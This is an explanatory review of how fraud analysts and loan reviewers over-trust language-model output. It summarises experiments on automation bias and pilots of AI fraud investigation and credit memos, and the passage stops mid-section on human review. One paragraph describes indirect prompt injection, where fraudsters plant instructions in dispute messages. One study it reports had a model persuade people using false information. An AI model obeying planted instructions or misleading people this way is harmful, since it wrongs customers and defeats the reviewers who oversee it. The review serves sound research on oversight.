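# Over-trust in language models in fraud and credit decisions, and whether human review and cautious thresholds protect against it

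## How fraud and credit decisions are made, and what language models do in them

Banks decide which card payments to allow and which applicants to lend to. For decades, scoring software has made many of these decisions, and staff have handled the cases it cannot settle. Since about 2023, banks have also used language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond to written requests in writing. A language model can summarise the history behind a suspicious payment, describe a score in words, draft the case for a loan or recommend a decision. A person often has to approve its output.

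Over-trust means following a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. Language models can lead to over-trust because their prose can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Banks rely on the person who approves the output to catch errors, but researchers and practitioners disagree about how well people do this. Some want a human to have the final say, others would rely on review much less, and others favor cautious thresholds that let software act alone only in the clearest cases. Much of the evidence comes from conventional scoring systems, so it matters whether a study tested one of those or a language model.

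### From data to score to outcome

*FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025) describes how card payments are usually checked for fraud. An online purchase from a shop the cardholder has never used before, for example, is first checked against a set of fixed rules. If it looks suspicious under those rules, a predictive model gives it a score meant to rise with the risk of fraud. A payment that scores above a set threshold becomes an alert, and a fraud analyst investigates it. The analyst gathers evidence, writes a report and labels the payment as fraudulent or legitimate. Banks usually add that label to the data that train the next version of the model, so an analyst's mistake can affect how later payments are scored.

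A bank can also set a second, higher threshold, above which the software stops the payment before any person has looked at it. That is blocking. Sending the payment to an analyst is flagging, whether or not the bank holds the money in the meantime. The scores between automatic approval and automatic refusal form the review band, where a person decides. (How a bank should place the two thresholds, and what blocking does to the people it hits by mistake, are large subjects of their own.)

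A loan application goes through a similar process. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Germany, describes it based on interviews with people who work in lending. A front-desk adviser takes the application and helps the customer avoid input errors. An outside credit bureau, such as Schufa, typically supplies a credit score based on data like income, existing debts and past repayment. The bank's own model uses this to estimate the risk of default and shows the result as a traffic light.

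| Signal | Outcome | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve | The system; front-desk staff have no say where the data are clear |
| Yellow | Review | A risk analyst, who examines the file and makes the final decision |
| Red | Refuse | The system, apart from exceptional cases that staff handle individually |

One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The adviser would never have thought the bank could offer them one, but a caseworker found the situation understandable and said, "Just process it manually." Parental leave lowers a household's income temporarily, so current income is a poor guide to whether the household can repay over 25 years, and a fixed rule based on it misses that. The case supports using human judgement, but it also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on whether an adviser thinks to ask.

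The German systems mostly use rigid if-then rules, and HIIG notes that adaptive AI is not yet common in creditworthiness checks there. HIIG's evidence is therefore about people working with rule-based systems, not language models.

### What rare fraud does to an alert queue

Scoring systems make two kinds of error. They produce a false positive when they treat a legitimate payment or a creditworthy applicant as bad, and a false negative when they treat a fraud or a loan that will default as good. The number of each that a reviewer sees depends heavily on how common fraud is, more than most people expect.

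Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its scoring model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the good payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The model's recall, the share of frauds that it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are fraud, is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%, so an analyst who opens an alert will usually be looking at an honest customer. Precision is this low even though the model is working properly, because good payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1 and a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the bank would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

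Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a system, because a system that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of payments correctly, while this one classifies just under 99% correctly.

Shuster and colleagues list alert volume first among the difficulties of fraud investigation, because analysts can become desensitised and miss the alerts that matter. The base rate is higher in lending. If 5% of applicants would default and the model had the same error rates, about 81% of its warnings would be right. But lenders seldom learn about their false positives, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan.

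### Seven jobs for a language model

Language models can be used at almost any point in this pipeline. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) sorts the published work by which of seven roles the model plays.

| Role | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels a payment, call or message as fraudulent or legitimate |
| Retrieval interface | Finds relevant records and answers questions from them |
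| Explanation generator | Puts the reasons for a score or verdict into words |
| Reviewer assistant | Summarises the file or drafts text for the person deciding |
| Agent | Investigates over several steps, choosing the next query as it goes |
| Feature extractor | Turns text or links between accounts into inputs for another model |
| Escalation component | Picks out cases for a stronger model or a person |

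The roles differ in how much the language model has shaped the decision before a person sees the case, and in what that person can check. A reviewer who sees only a score can't spot a mistake the model made when extracting the features behind it. A reviewer assistant's output appears on the screen in plain English, so a careful reader could catch a mistake in it, though a hurried one could accept it.

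Language models add a risk specific to them, because case files contain text that fraudsters wrote. For example, a message in a dispute can carry hidden instructions to the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Gabani cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable. Individual attempts succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, but a fraudster can make many attempts.

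The public literature barely addresses how well the models perform in live use. None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources in the survey gives calibration evidence, a clean figure for the time taken per decision, or the dollar cost per decision. Most report accuracy on stored data instead. The lack of calibration evidence matters most for over-trust. A model is well calibrated if its scores match actual rates, so that about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out bad. Without evidence of this, a reviewer has no good way to know how much weight to give a model's stated 90%, and a threshold based on such scores is equally uncertain.

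There are several reasons to be cautious about the zeros. Gabani worked alone, so no second coder checked the classifications. Bank card fraud gets little coverage because most of the published work comes from universities or concerns telecoms. Gabani also searched harder for deployment evidence in content moderation than in fraud, and banks may well have such figures but not publish them, so that fraudsters can't use them. A spot check in July 2026, after the main count had closed, found a few newer papers with calibration or latency results, including a system for payment disputes with an explicit time budget. For now, Gabani finds the best support for hybrid designs, in which conventional models handle routine decisions and language models explain, escalate or investigate.

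### A language model investigates a card alert

The FAA Framework ("fraud analyst assistant") of Shuster and colleagues is one of the most detailed public examples of a language model as investigator. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and starts where the scoring model stops, with an alert. An investigation runs like this:

1. The framework sends the model a transaction number and a note that the payment may be fraudulent. The model looks the payment up in the database and displays its details.
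2. The model plans one line of inquiry, for example how far the purchase took place from the cardholder's home.
3. It writes and runs computer code to pursue that line, by querying the database, computing a statistic or drawing a chart. A second copy of GPT-4o describes any chart in words.
4. It interprets the result alongside the earlier evidence, then either begins another round or stops. Its instructions allow it to stop only when no new direction might change the verdict.
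5. A report-writing component lists every step and every piece of evidence, then cuts the list down to the items it rates most important.
6. A final component, the "detective agent", reads the shortened report and labels the payment fraudulent or legitimate.

Across 500 cases, an investigation took about seven steps on average, ranging from 5.5 to 7.3 depending on the dataset and whether the chart reader was on. Roughly a fifth of the steps contributed nothing to the verdict. The framework reached 97.6% precision and 98.4% recall on one dataset, and 98.8% and 99.2% on the other.

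Those precision figures would not carry over to a bank, because half of the payments in the test were fraudulent (250 of 500). The framework's results on the first dataset imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the legitimate payments as fraud. In the queue of 1,079 alerts above, the same error rates would produce about 79 correct fraud verdicts and 24 wrong ones, a precision of 77%. That is still far above 7%, but it is probably too high an estimate, because the legitimate payments in a real queue are there because they look suspicious, and because both datasets were synthetic. In one of them, most merchant names contained the word "fraud", which the researchers had to remove to make the test meaningful.

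The other half of the evaluation, on the quality of the evidence, needs even more caution because the grader was another language model. It gave the framework's evidence high marks for relevance and logic. Gabani counts the study among only three of the 18 that offer evidence about humans or users, which seems generous, since fraud analysts did not grade the reports or use them to decide cases.

An analyst using this system would receive a tidy report and a verdict based on the same selection of evidence, so checking one against the other will nearly always show that they match. The framework displays each step as it happens, so an analyst who suspects that the report left something out can go back and look. The experiment had no human participants, so it didn't test whether an analyst with several hundred alerts waiting would do this.

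### A language model drafts a credit memo

In lending, an analyst sets out the case for a loan to a company in a credit memo. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a pilot at an unnamed large global bank. An analyst uploads company filings, broker research and the bank's own financial spreadsheets. The language model drafts one of the memo's 13 sections with citations, the analyst edits the draft, and an automated step checks it against the bank's credit policy. One of the model's instructions is never to present an undrawn credit line as a source of repayment, a mistake that a well-written draft could still contain.

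People graded the output of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4. The main measure was the hallucination rate, meaning the share of sentences making a factual claim that the permitted documents do not support. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini and 3.2% for Llama, both within the bank's preset target of under 5%. Gemini included 99% of the points an expert expected and Llama 96%. The text reflected at least part of the cited passage in 88% of Gemini's citations and 76% of Llama's. Gemini did worse on the policy check, missing one in five of the problems it should have flagged, while Llama missed one in 20.

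These numbers are good and come from real corporate lending documents, but they are rough. The pilot did not record how many items the graders assessed or how much they agreed, some graders knew which texts came from a model, and the two models may not have run under the same conditions.

For over-trust, the most useful part of the paper is a number that the pilot lacks. Ali and colleagues define the reviewer catch rate as the share of deliberately planted errors that a reviewer finds, and they estimate what gets past review as

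errors reaching the decision ≈ hallucination rate × (1 − reviewer catch rate).

They did not measure the catch rate. They hypothesize that it is below 70% for fluent drafts with citations and falls as the model improves, presumably because reviewers who rarely find errors stop looking. In an illustrative case, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors from a model with a 3.2% hallucination rate lets through 0.96%. If a better model halves the hallucination rate to 1.6% but the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, the share that gets through is still 0.96%. The bank would have paid for a model twice as reliable, but its decisions would rest on just as many unsupported sentences. Nobody knows whether real reviewers' catch rates fall that far, but a bank could easily test the hypothesis in-house.

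### How far banks have gone

The best recent count of AI use in UK finance comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results, published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of the systems they reported. In the 2024 survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases, according to Sisodia's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). The two surveys had different respondents and categories, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

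A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents, meaning AI systems that can carry out a task over several steps. About 80% had deployed agents, all or nearly all to support human decisions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within the coming year.

In 46% of the firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% reported agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. People may therefore be less firmly in charge than the widely reported 2% suggests. When a rule lets an agent act, a reviewer may never see the case, and protection depends on whoever wrote the rule. These figures cover the whole of finance, where coding and office productivity agents were the most common types, so they don't show how many fraud or credit desks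 work this way.

Firms also depend on systems they do not understand well. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A bank's reviewers can hardly know when to doubt a model that the bank itself does not understand. The sample is small, and the firms assessed themselves, which probably makes them look better than they are.

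The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that more than 80% of financial firms worldwide used AI and 52% were experimenting with AI agents, according to Retail Banker International.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Some German lending staff were unsure whether lending systems ran on fixed rules or AI, and what limits those systems had. HIIG warns that when people know so little about a system, its recommendations risk being "accepted uncritically or questioned too much". Over-trust shows in behaviour when a reviewer accepts wrong advice. Under-trust, which psychologists also call algorithm aversion, means rejecting correct output.

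Both terms compare a person's reliance with the system's accuracy, so the amount of reliance proves little by itself. If a system makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right, two reviewers could each override five with very different results. One overrides the five wrong recommendations and ends up with no errors. The other overrides five correct recommendations and accepts the five wrong ones, making five errors from under-trust and five from over-trust. A bank that monitors only override rates could not tell these reviewers apart, because both agreed with the system 95% of the time.

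Trusting an assistant too little can also let fraud through. Suppose an assistant reviews the 1,079 alerts with the error rates that the FAA Framework achieved on its first dataset. An analyst who accepts every verdict wrongly treats about 24 honest customers as fraudsters and misses roughly one fraud. Another analyst distrusts the assistant and clears every alert because 93% are false alarms, which lets all 80 frauds through. Ignoring an assistant this accurate lets through far more fraud than following it. The comparison could easily reverse with an inaccurate assistant, and if that assistant writes equally well, the analyst cannot tell from the prose which one they are using.

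Either failure can lead to wrongly refusing a customer or wrongly approving one. An analyst who over-trusts the model refuses an honest customer when its "fraud" verdict is wrong and pays a thief when its "legitimate" verdict is wrong. In lending, an officer who accepts a mistaken red signal turns away the family on parental leave, while one who dismisses a correct red signal lends to people who cannot repay, which hurts them as well as the bank.

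## Why reviewers defer to fluent model output

If a bad assistant writes as well as a good one, a reviewer needs something other than the quality of the writing to decide how far to follow it. Checking every case from scratch would be safest but would make the assistant pointless. Psychologists call the tendency to act on wrong automated advice, or to miss what a system did not flag, automation bias. The problem is older than language models. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes pilots who followed faulty cockpit alerts while their own instruments contradicted them.

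Reviewers on a fraud or credit desk probably defer for several reasons at once. Some of these reasons are stronger with language models, because the advice comes with an argument. Most of the experiments used students or paid online volunteers, and some used conventional models, so they are better evidence of how people behave in general than of how often bank staff make mistakes.

### Polish mistaken for accuracy

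People who write clearly, cite their sources and sound sure of themselves often know their subject, so it is reasonable to rely partly on these signs when taking advice from a person. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signs are much less useful with language models. A model can produce fluent, assertive and tidily structured text, complete with citations, whether or not the content is true. Models also don't reliably express doubt, so the hesitation that would make a reviewer look twice is often missing. One of the paper's examples is a court brief that lawyers filed without knowing that six of the cases it cited did not exist.

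Credit memos have the same weakness. A reviewer who treats any citation as proof would have accepted every mismatched citation in Ali and colleagues' bank pilot.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wording more directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. They showed people a model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The model's internal confidence tracked its accuracy better than people's estimates did. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, the gap between that confidence and people's estimates narrowed, so the original wording caused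 at least part of the overestimation.

Another experiment tested whether discussing a question with a language model sways people more than seeing only its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 psychology students answer questions on science, logic and probability, then gave them a language model's advice on five of the questions. On the last of the five, the advice always contradicted a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. Some students could discuss the question with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Of the students who saw only the message, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question.

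In another of their experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The models' messages were about four times as long. Nearly everyone who talked to a model realised it was a model, so mistaking it for a human expert doesn't explain why they deferred.

Fluent argument does carry some information, though. On the earlier questions, among students who never learned the right answers, the model persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line messages showed no such difference. Discussion apparently helped students recognise good advice, but it also made bad advice much more persuasive than it was in a one-line message. Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to use false information. A bank's assistant has no such instruction, so the 42% is probably higher than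 a bank would see from ordinary mistakes.

### Explanations and the feeling of understanding

Banks often add explanations to a model's score so that a reviewer can see when the model is wrong. Methods for showing why a model reached its output are called explainable AI (XAI). *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach on loan decisions. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications described by 11 features, such as income, loan amount and credit history.

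Every participant first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. Then they saw a model's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. The groups differed only in how the advice was explained to them:

- One group saw the advice with no explanation.
- A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. It showed, for example, which features mattered most, and what smallest change to the application would flip the verdict.
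- A third group got the same explanations through a scripted chat, by choosing from set questions.
- A fourth group used a similar chat that steered them back to the features they had named as their own reasons.
- The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which fetched the relevant explanations and put them into prose.

The language model only explained another system's advice about the applicants. Banks use language models in the same way when they have them describe conventional credit scores.

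Rather than rely on agreement rates alone, the researchers looked at the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and split them by who was right. Their measure of rightly keeping one's own answer, which they call relative positive self-reliance, is

self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

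A score of 1 means the person never gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and 0 means they always did. A matching measure is how often the person switched when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

| Group | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched to right advice | Agreed with the advice overall | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 22 |
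| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Chat built on the user's reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 62 |

Without explanations, participants kept their correct answers somewhat more than half the time. They did so 29% of the time with a dashboard and 11% of the time with the language-model agent. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

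People could lose most of their resistance to wrong advice without becoming less accurate because the advice was usually right, so greater deference also corrected some of their mistakes. Suppose someone starts with six right answers out of ten, and the advice wrongly contradicts one of those and correctly contradicts two of the wrong ones. At the average rates in the table, that person would finish with about 6.3 right answers without explanations and about 6.1 with the agent. A bank that tracked only accuracy would see almost no change, even though its reviewers had nearly stopped catching the model's errors.

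He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people think they understand how something works better than they do. They did not measure the illusion itself, but some of their results fit it. The people who used the agent were worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that had driven the advice. They also did not report more trust in the system than the dashboard group, which supports the view of Ibrahim and colleagues that over-reliance is a behavior rather than an attitude. A bank that surveyed its analysts about trust could easily miss over-reliance.

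Reviewers may also defer for the simpler reason that all five kinds of explanation describe why the model reached its verdict, and none gives independent evidence that the verdict is right. An accurate account of a mistaken judgement (income was high, the loan was small, so approve) can sound just as sensible as an account of a good one. Reading more explanations therefore only gives a reviewer more reasons to accept the model's verdict.

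Haste doesn't explain these results. The agent's users resisted wrong advice least, even though they spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group without explanations.

The comparison between 0.57 and 0.11 needs some care. The participants were online volunteers, not bankers, and more than three quarters had no background in machine learning. The model was wrong on only three of the ten cases, so each person's self-reliance score depended on at most three decisions. The researchers preregistered the other four conditions, fixing those hypotheses and that design before collecting data, but added the language-model condition later as a follow-up. Users of the language-model agent did significantly worse than the dashboard group, but not significantly worse than users of either scripted chat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interactive explanations increase deference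 to wrong advice, but weaker evidence that a language model increases it more than a scripted chat does.

The model alone was 70% accurate, so accepting all its advice would have beaten the average participant in each of the five groups. Participants were therefore poor at telling which advice to reject on this task, and rejecting more of it would not necessarily have helped.

### Responsibility shifted to the system

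Reviewers may also check less because the decision no longer feels like theirs. Trevor Barran, who runs a company that connects businesses to specialty lenders, sometimes hears executives say "the LLM said I should do this", according to American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*. AI "employees" are becoming scapegoats for workplace mistakes, according to research that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. People usually think harder about a decision they expect to defend, so a reviewer who can blame the software has less reason to make the effort.

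Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure this. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw a system's recommendation and could change their answer. The system was a conventional classifier, not a language model. It was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car each recommendation was based on.

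Over the 12 cases, participants on average abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation once, and corrected a wrong answer because of a right recommendation 0.6 times. They would have done better without the system, though their record is not terrible for people who found the task difficult and got no feedback.

The researchers then used survey answers to trace how explanations might have affected these choices. Participants who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. In the statistical model, transparency was related to wrongly abandoning an answer in three ways:

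| Path from perceived transparency | Estimated effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the system | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who understand a recommendation reject more of the bad ones, which is the direct effect designers hope for. But the combined effects of trust and responsibility more than cancelled out this benefit. Responsibility mattered about as much as trust, which suggests that convincing a reviewer that a model is fallible would address only part of the problem.

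The experiment supports this account less firmly than it appears from the table. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and seeing them correlated very weakly with trust, responsibility and following wrong advice (all about 0.1, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people). The strong links are between survey answers that participants gave after the task, and someone who had followed the system throughout might well have decided afterwards that it was competent and responsible. Estimating car prices online also has no real consequences. A fraud analyst who signs a report, and may have to justify it to an auditor, has more reason to feel responsible, although an analyst who signs hundreds of reports may feel less responsible each time.

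### Attention and the price of checking

A reviewer who carefully checks a good model will repeatedly find that it was right. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have started to worry that staff become bored and miss mistakes when models are right most of the time. Ali and colleagues rely on the same idea when they hypothesize that a reviewer catches a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves.

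Careful checks would rarely find an error in the alert queue from the previous section. If an assistant with the FAA Framework's error rates gave verdicts on all 1,079 alerts, about 25 would be wrong, so an analyst would have to check 43 alerts, on average, to find one error. If a proper check took ten minutes, that would be about seven hours of work per error found, and about 180 hours for the whole queue. An analyst whose manager counts closed cases has a strong reason to skim, even though each of the 25 errors could lead to a blocked customer or a stolen payment.

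Researchers disagree about whether people skim model output deliberately or drift into it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as typically unintentional, and note that people with limited time and attention tend to accept an output when a task demands more than they can process. Le and Kunz, writing for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, use the term "AI complacency" for employees who intentionally skip validation when output looks polished. The same analyst could do both at different times. The difference matters to a bank because an on-screen warning might help someone whose attention has drifted but would do little for someone who has concluded that checking isn't worth the effort.

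Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and had to say whether the figure shown above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, modelling the mistakes on ones that language models had made on the same kind of table. Credit analysts do a similar task when they check the numbers in a draft against a company's filings.

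In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had to type in the right value. The extra step made people reject fewer figures and accept more wrong ones. This result stands out in the abstract of the published version, but the effect was small, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing step, at 68% against 66%. People who rejected fewer figures also rejected fewer correct ones. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, the researchers found no effect on accuracy. With a model that is usually right, making it harder to disagree could raise a bank's overall accuracy while letting more of the model's errors through.

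The participants' success depended much more on the kind of mistake:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions given in the instructions | 31% |

Language models rarely mistype a digit. Their errors are more likely to be of the last kind, where the number is in the document but doesn't mean what the text implies. One example is an undrawn credit line presented as a source of repayment, which the memo pilot's instructions warned against. A trained credit analyst would know that rule better than an online volunteer knows emissions accounting, so 31% is probably too pessimistic for a bank, but the order of difficulty may well be the same.

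Participants generally spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). They sped up from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because participants were already trying hard. Opinions about AI mattered more than the bonus. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones.

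The evidence on time pressure is less clear. The simple correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero, but people who took longer were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Participants in the experiment did not have customers waiting, however, and He and colleagues found the most deference among the people who took longest. Reviewers probably need time to check, but they may not gain much from it if they spend it reading the model's own explanations.

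### What experience teaches a reviewer

Early over-trust would matter less if experience corrected it over the thousands of cases a fraud analyst handles. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this over a short session. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how participants treated the next seven, possibly because participants had to notice the early errors themselves.

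Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people need feedback to judge how reliable a language model is. Students had four conversations with a model that was right every time, half the time or never. In a fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows the share who settled on the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

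| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | After a model that was always right | After a model that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had right and was sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became warier of the bad model, though not wary enough. Even after watching it get four out of four wrong, 61% accepted its next answer on a question they were unsure about. Students who did not learn the answers followed a model that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.)

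In the first experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one, but they didn't act on this. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin cautiously and trust the model more as it proved reliable.

The left-hand results are more worrying for a bank, because a bank's model will usually have a good record. Among students who had seen the model get four answers right, 67% abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the model gave a wrong one. Among students who had received the same good advice but never learned that it was right, 38% did. Feedback taught people how accurate the model had been on average, which helps them decide whether to use it, but it didn't teach them to recognize when the model was wrong.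 Experience can therefore increase over-trust in a good model, even though it can reduce over-trust in a bad one.

In a study of a different kind of task, people also adjusted, but not very far. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool making ten diagrams, of which one, three or five came out wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

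If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth an average of $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, from the most reliable tool to the least. Bids fell by six cents while the value fell by 20 cents. People bid well below the value of the most reliable tool, which looks like under-trust, and close to the value of the least reliable one. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so well.

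The researchers found no significant difference between how much mistakes on easy diagrams and mistakes on hard ones put people off. They had expected the easy mistakes to matter more, since a tool that fails at something simple is harder to predict. If reviewers react the same way, an assistant that gets a simple sum wrong in a loan file would not make them much more suspicious of its harder judgements.

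Banks can't easily give their reviewers the kind of feedback that helped in the laboratory. A cardholder may dispute a fraudulent payment weeks after an analyst cleared it, when the analyst has forgotten the case. A loan can take years to default, and a refusal usually brings no feedback. In fraud work the feedback can also be circular. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict and labels an honest payment as fraud, the bank will record the assistant as correct unless the customer successfully complains. Such an analyst is closer to the students who never saw the answers. After a year of these cases, the analyst may trust the assistant more but have no better idea of when it fails.

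### Trained professionals

Students and online volunteers have little at stake and no training in the task, but wrong advice from a model can also mislead trained professionals. The closest test of this comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the others.

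Medical expertise and AI training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. The gap of about 12 points probably overstates how far that advice misled them, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases. Some of the gap may come from the good advice that the misled group did not get on the other three cases. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The trial was also small, and written cases leave out the examinations and follow-up questions that might expose a wrong diagnosis in a clinic.

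It is unclear whether anyone has run an equivalent trial with fraud analysts or loan officers, giving them language-model advice with planted errors and counting how many they catch, but it seems unlikely because Gabani found so little evidence about human users in the research on fraud systems. Until someone publishes one, any figure for how often bank reviewers accept a language model's mistakes is a guess.

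Reviewers do not always defer to a model. A European Commission experiment found under-trust instead. Bank staff also have some advantages over the people in most of these studies, since they know their products and rules, and some have seen many similar cases. In all the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. A loan officer who is sure that a household on parental leave can repay may well resist a fluent memo that recommends refusal. But the evidence is mixed for cases in the review band, so the officer will often be less sure of the answer and easier to sway.

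## The case for a human reviewer with the final say

People who want a reviewer to have the final say usually accept that reviewers sometimes follow a model's bad advice. They argue that an experienced reviewer corrects enough of its mistakes to make up for this. The reviewer may know things the model doesn't, may notice that the model's reasons don't fit the case, and can answer for the decision.

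Several field studies have tested parts of this argument on real lending and investment decisions, so they are more relevant to a bank than most laboratory experiments. But the advice in these studies came from conventional models, not language models, and none of the studies covered fraud alerts.

### What a reviewer may know that a model doesn't

Lenders distinguish between hard information, such as income, debts and repayment history, and soft information, which is difficult to turn into numbers. Soft information includes whether a shop owner gives a believable explanation for a bad year. The caseworker in HIIG's parental-leave example also looked beyond the numbers.

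Liu (2022) writes in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* that software is better at processing hard information. But the loan officers in that study used striking figures, such as a large jump in cash flow, to decide where to look for soft information. A model could therefore weigh the figures while an officer finds out what explains the striking ones. More than one person may do this work, and HIIG considers the usual picture of a single human monitoring a machine unrealistic.

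A reviewer can also explain a refusal to the applicant or defend an approval to a manager, and the bank can reward or penalise the reviewer for the result. Supporters of human review don't necessarily want reviewers to have unlimited discretion. Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who studies how people work with algorithms, argues in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that accountability rests with the entire decision-making system. On that view, a bank would have to set rules for when staff may override a model and regularly check how overrides affect mistaken approvals and refusals.

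### A few well-chosen overrides

Lu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested whether reviewers can disagree with a model when it is wrong. In their field experiment, loan officers first decided on an application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers created four conditions by varying how much the officers knew about each applicant and whether they could see the main reasons behind the recommendation.

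Officers working with the algorithm made better final decisions than either did alone, counting both correct approvals and correct refusals. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing officers the algorithm's reasons increased this benefit when they had rich information about the applicant, but reduced it when they had little.

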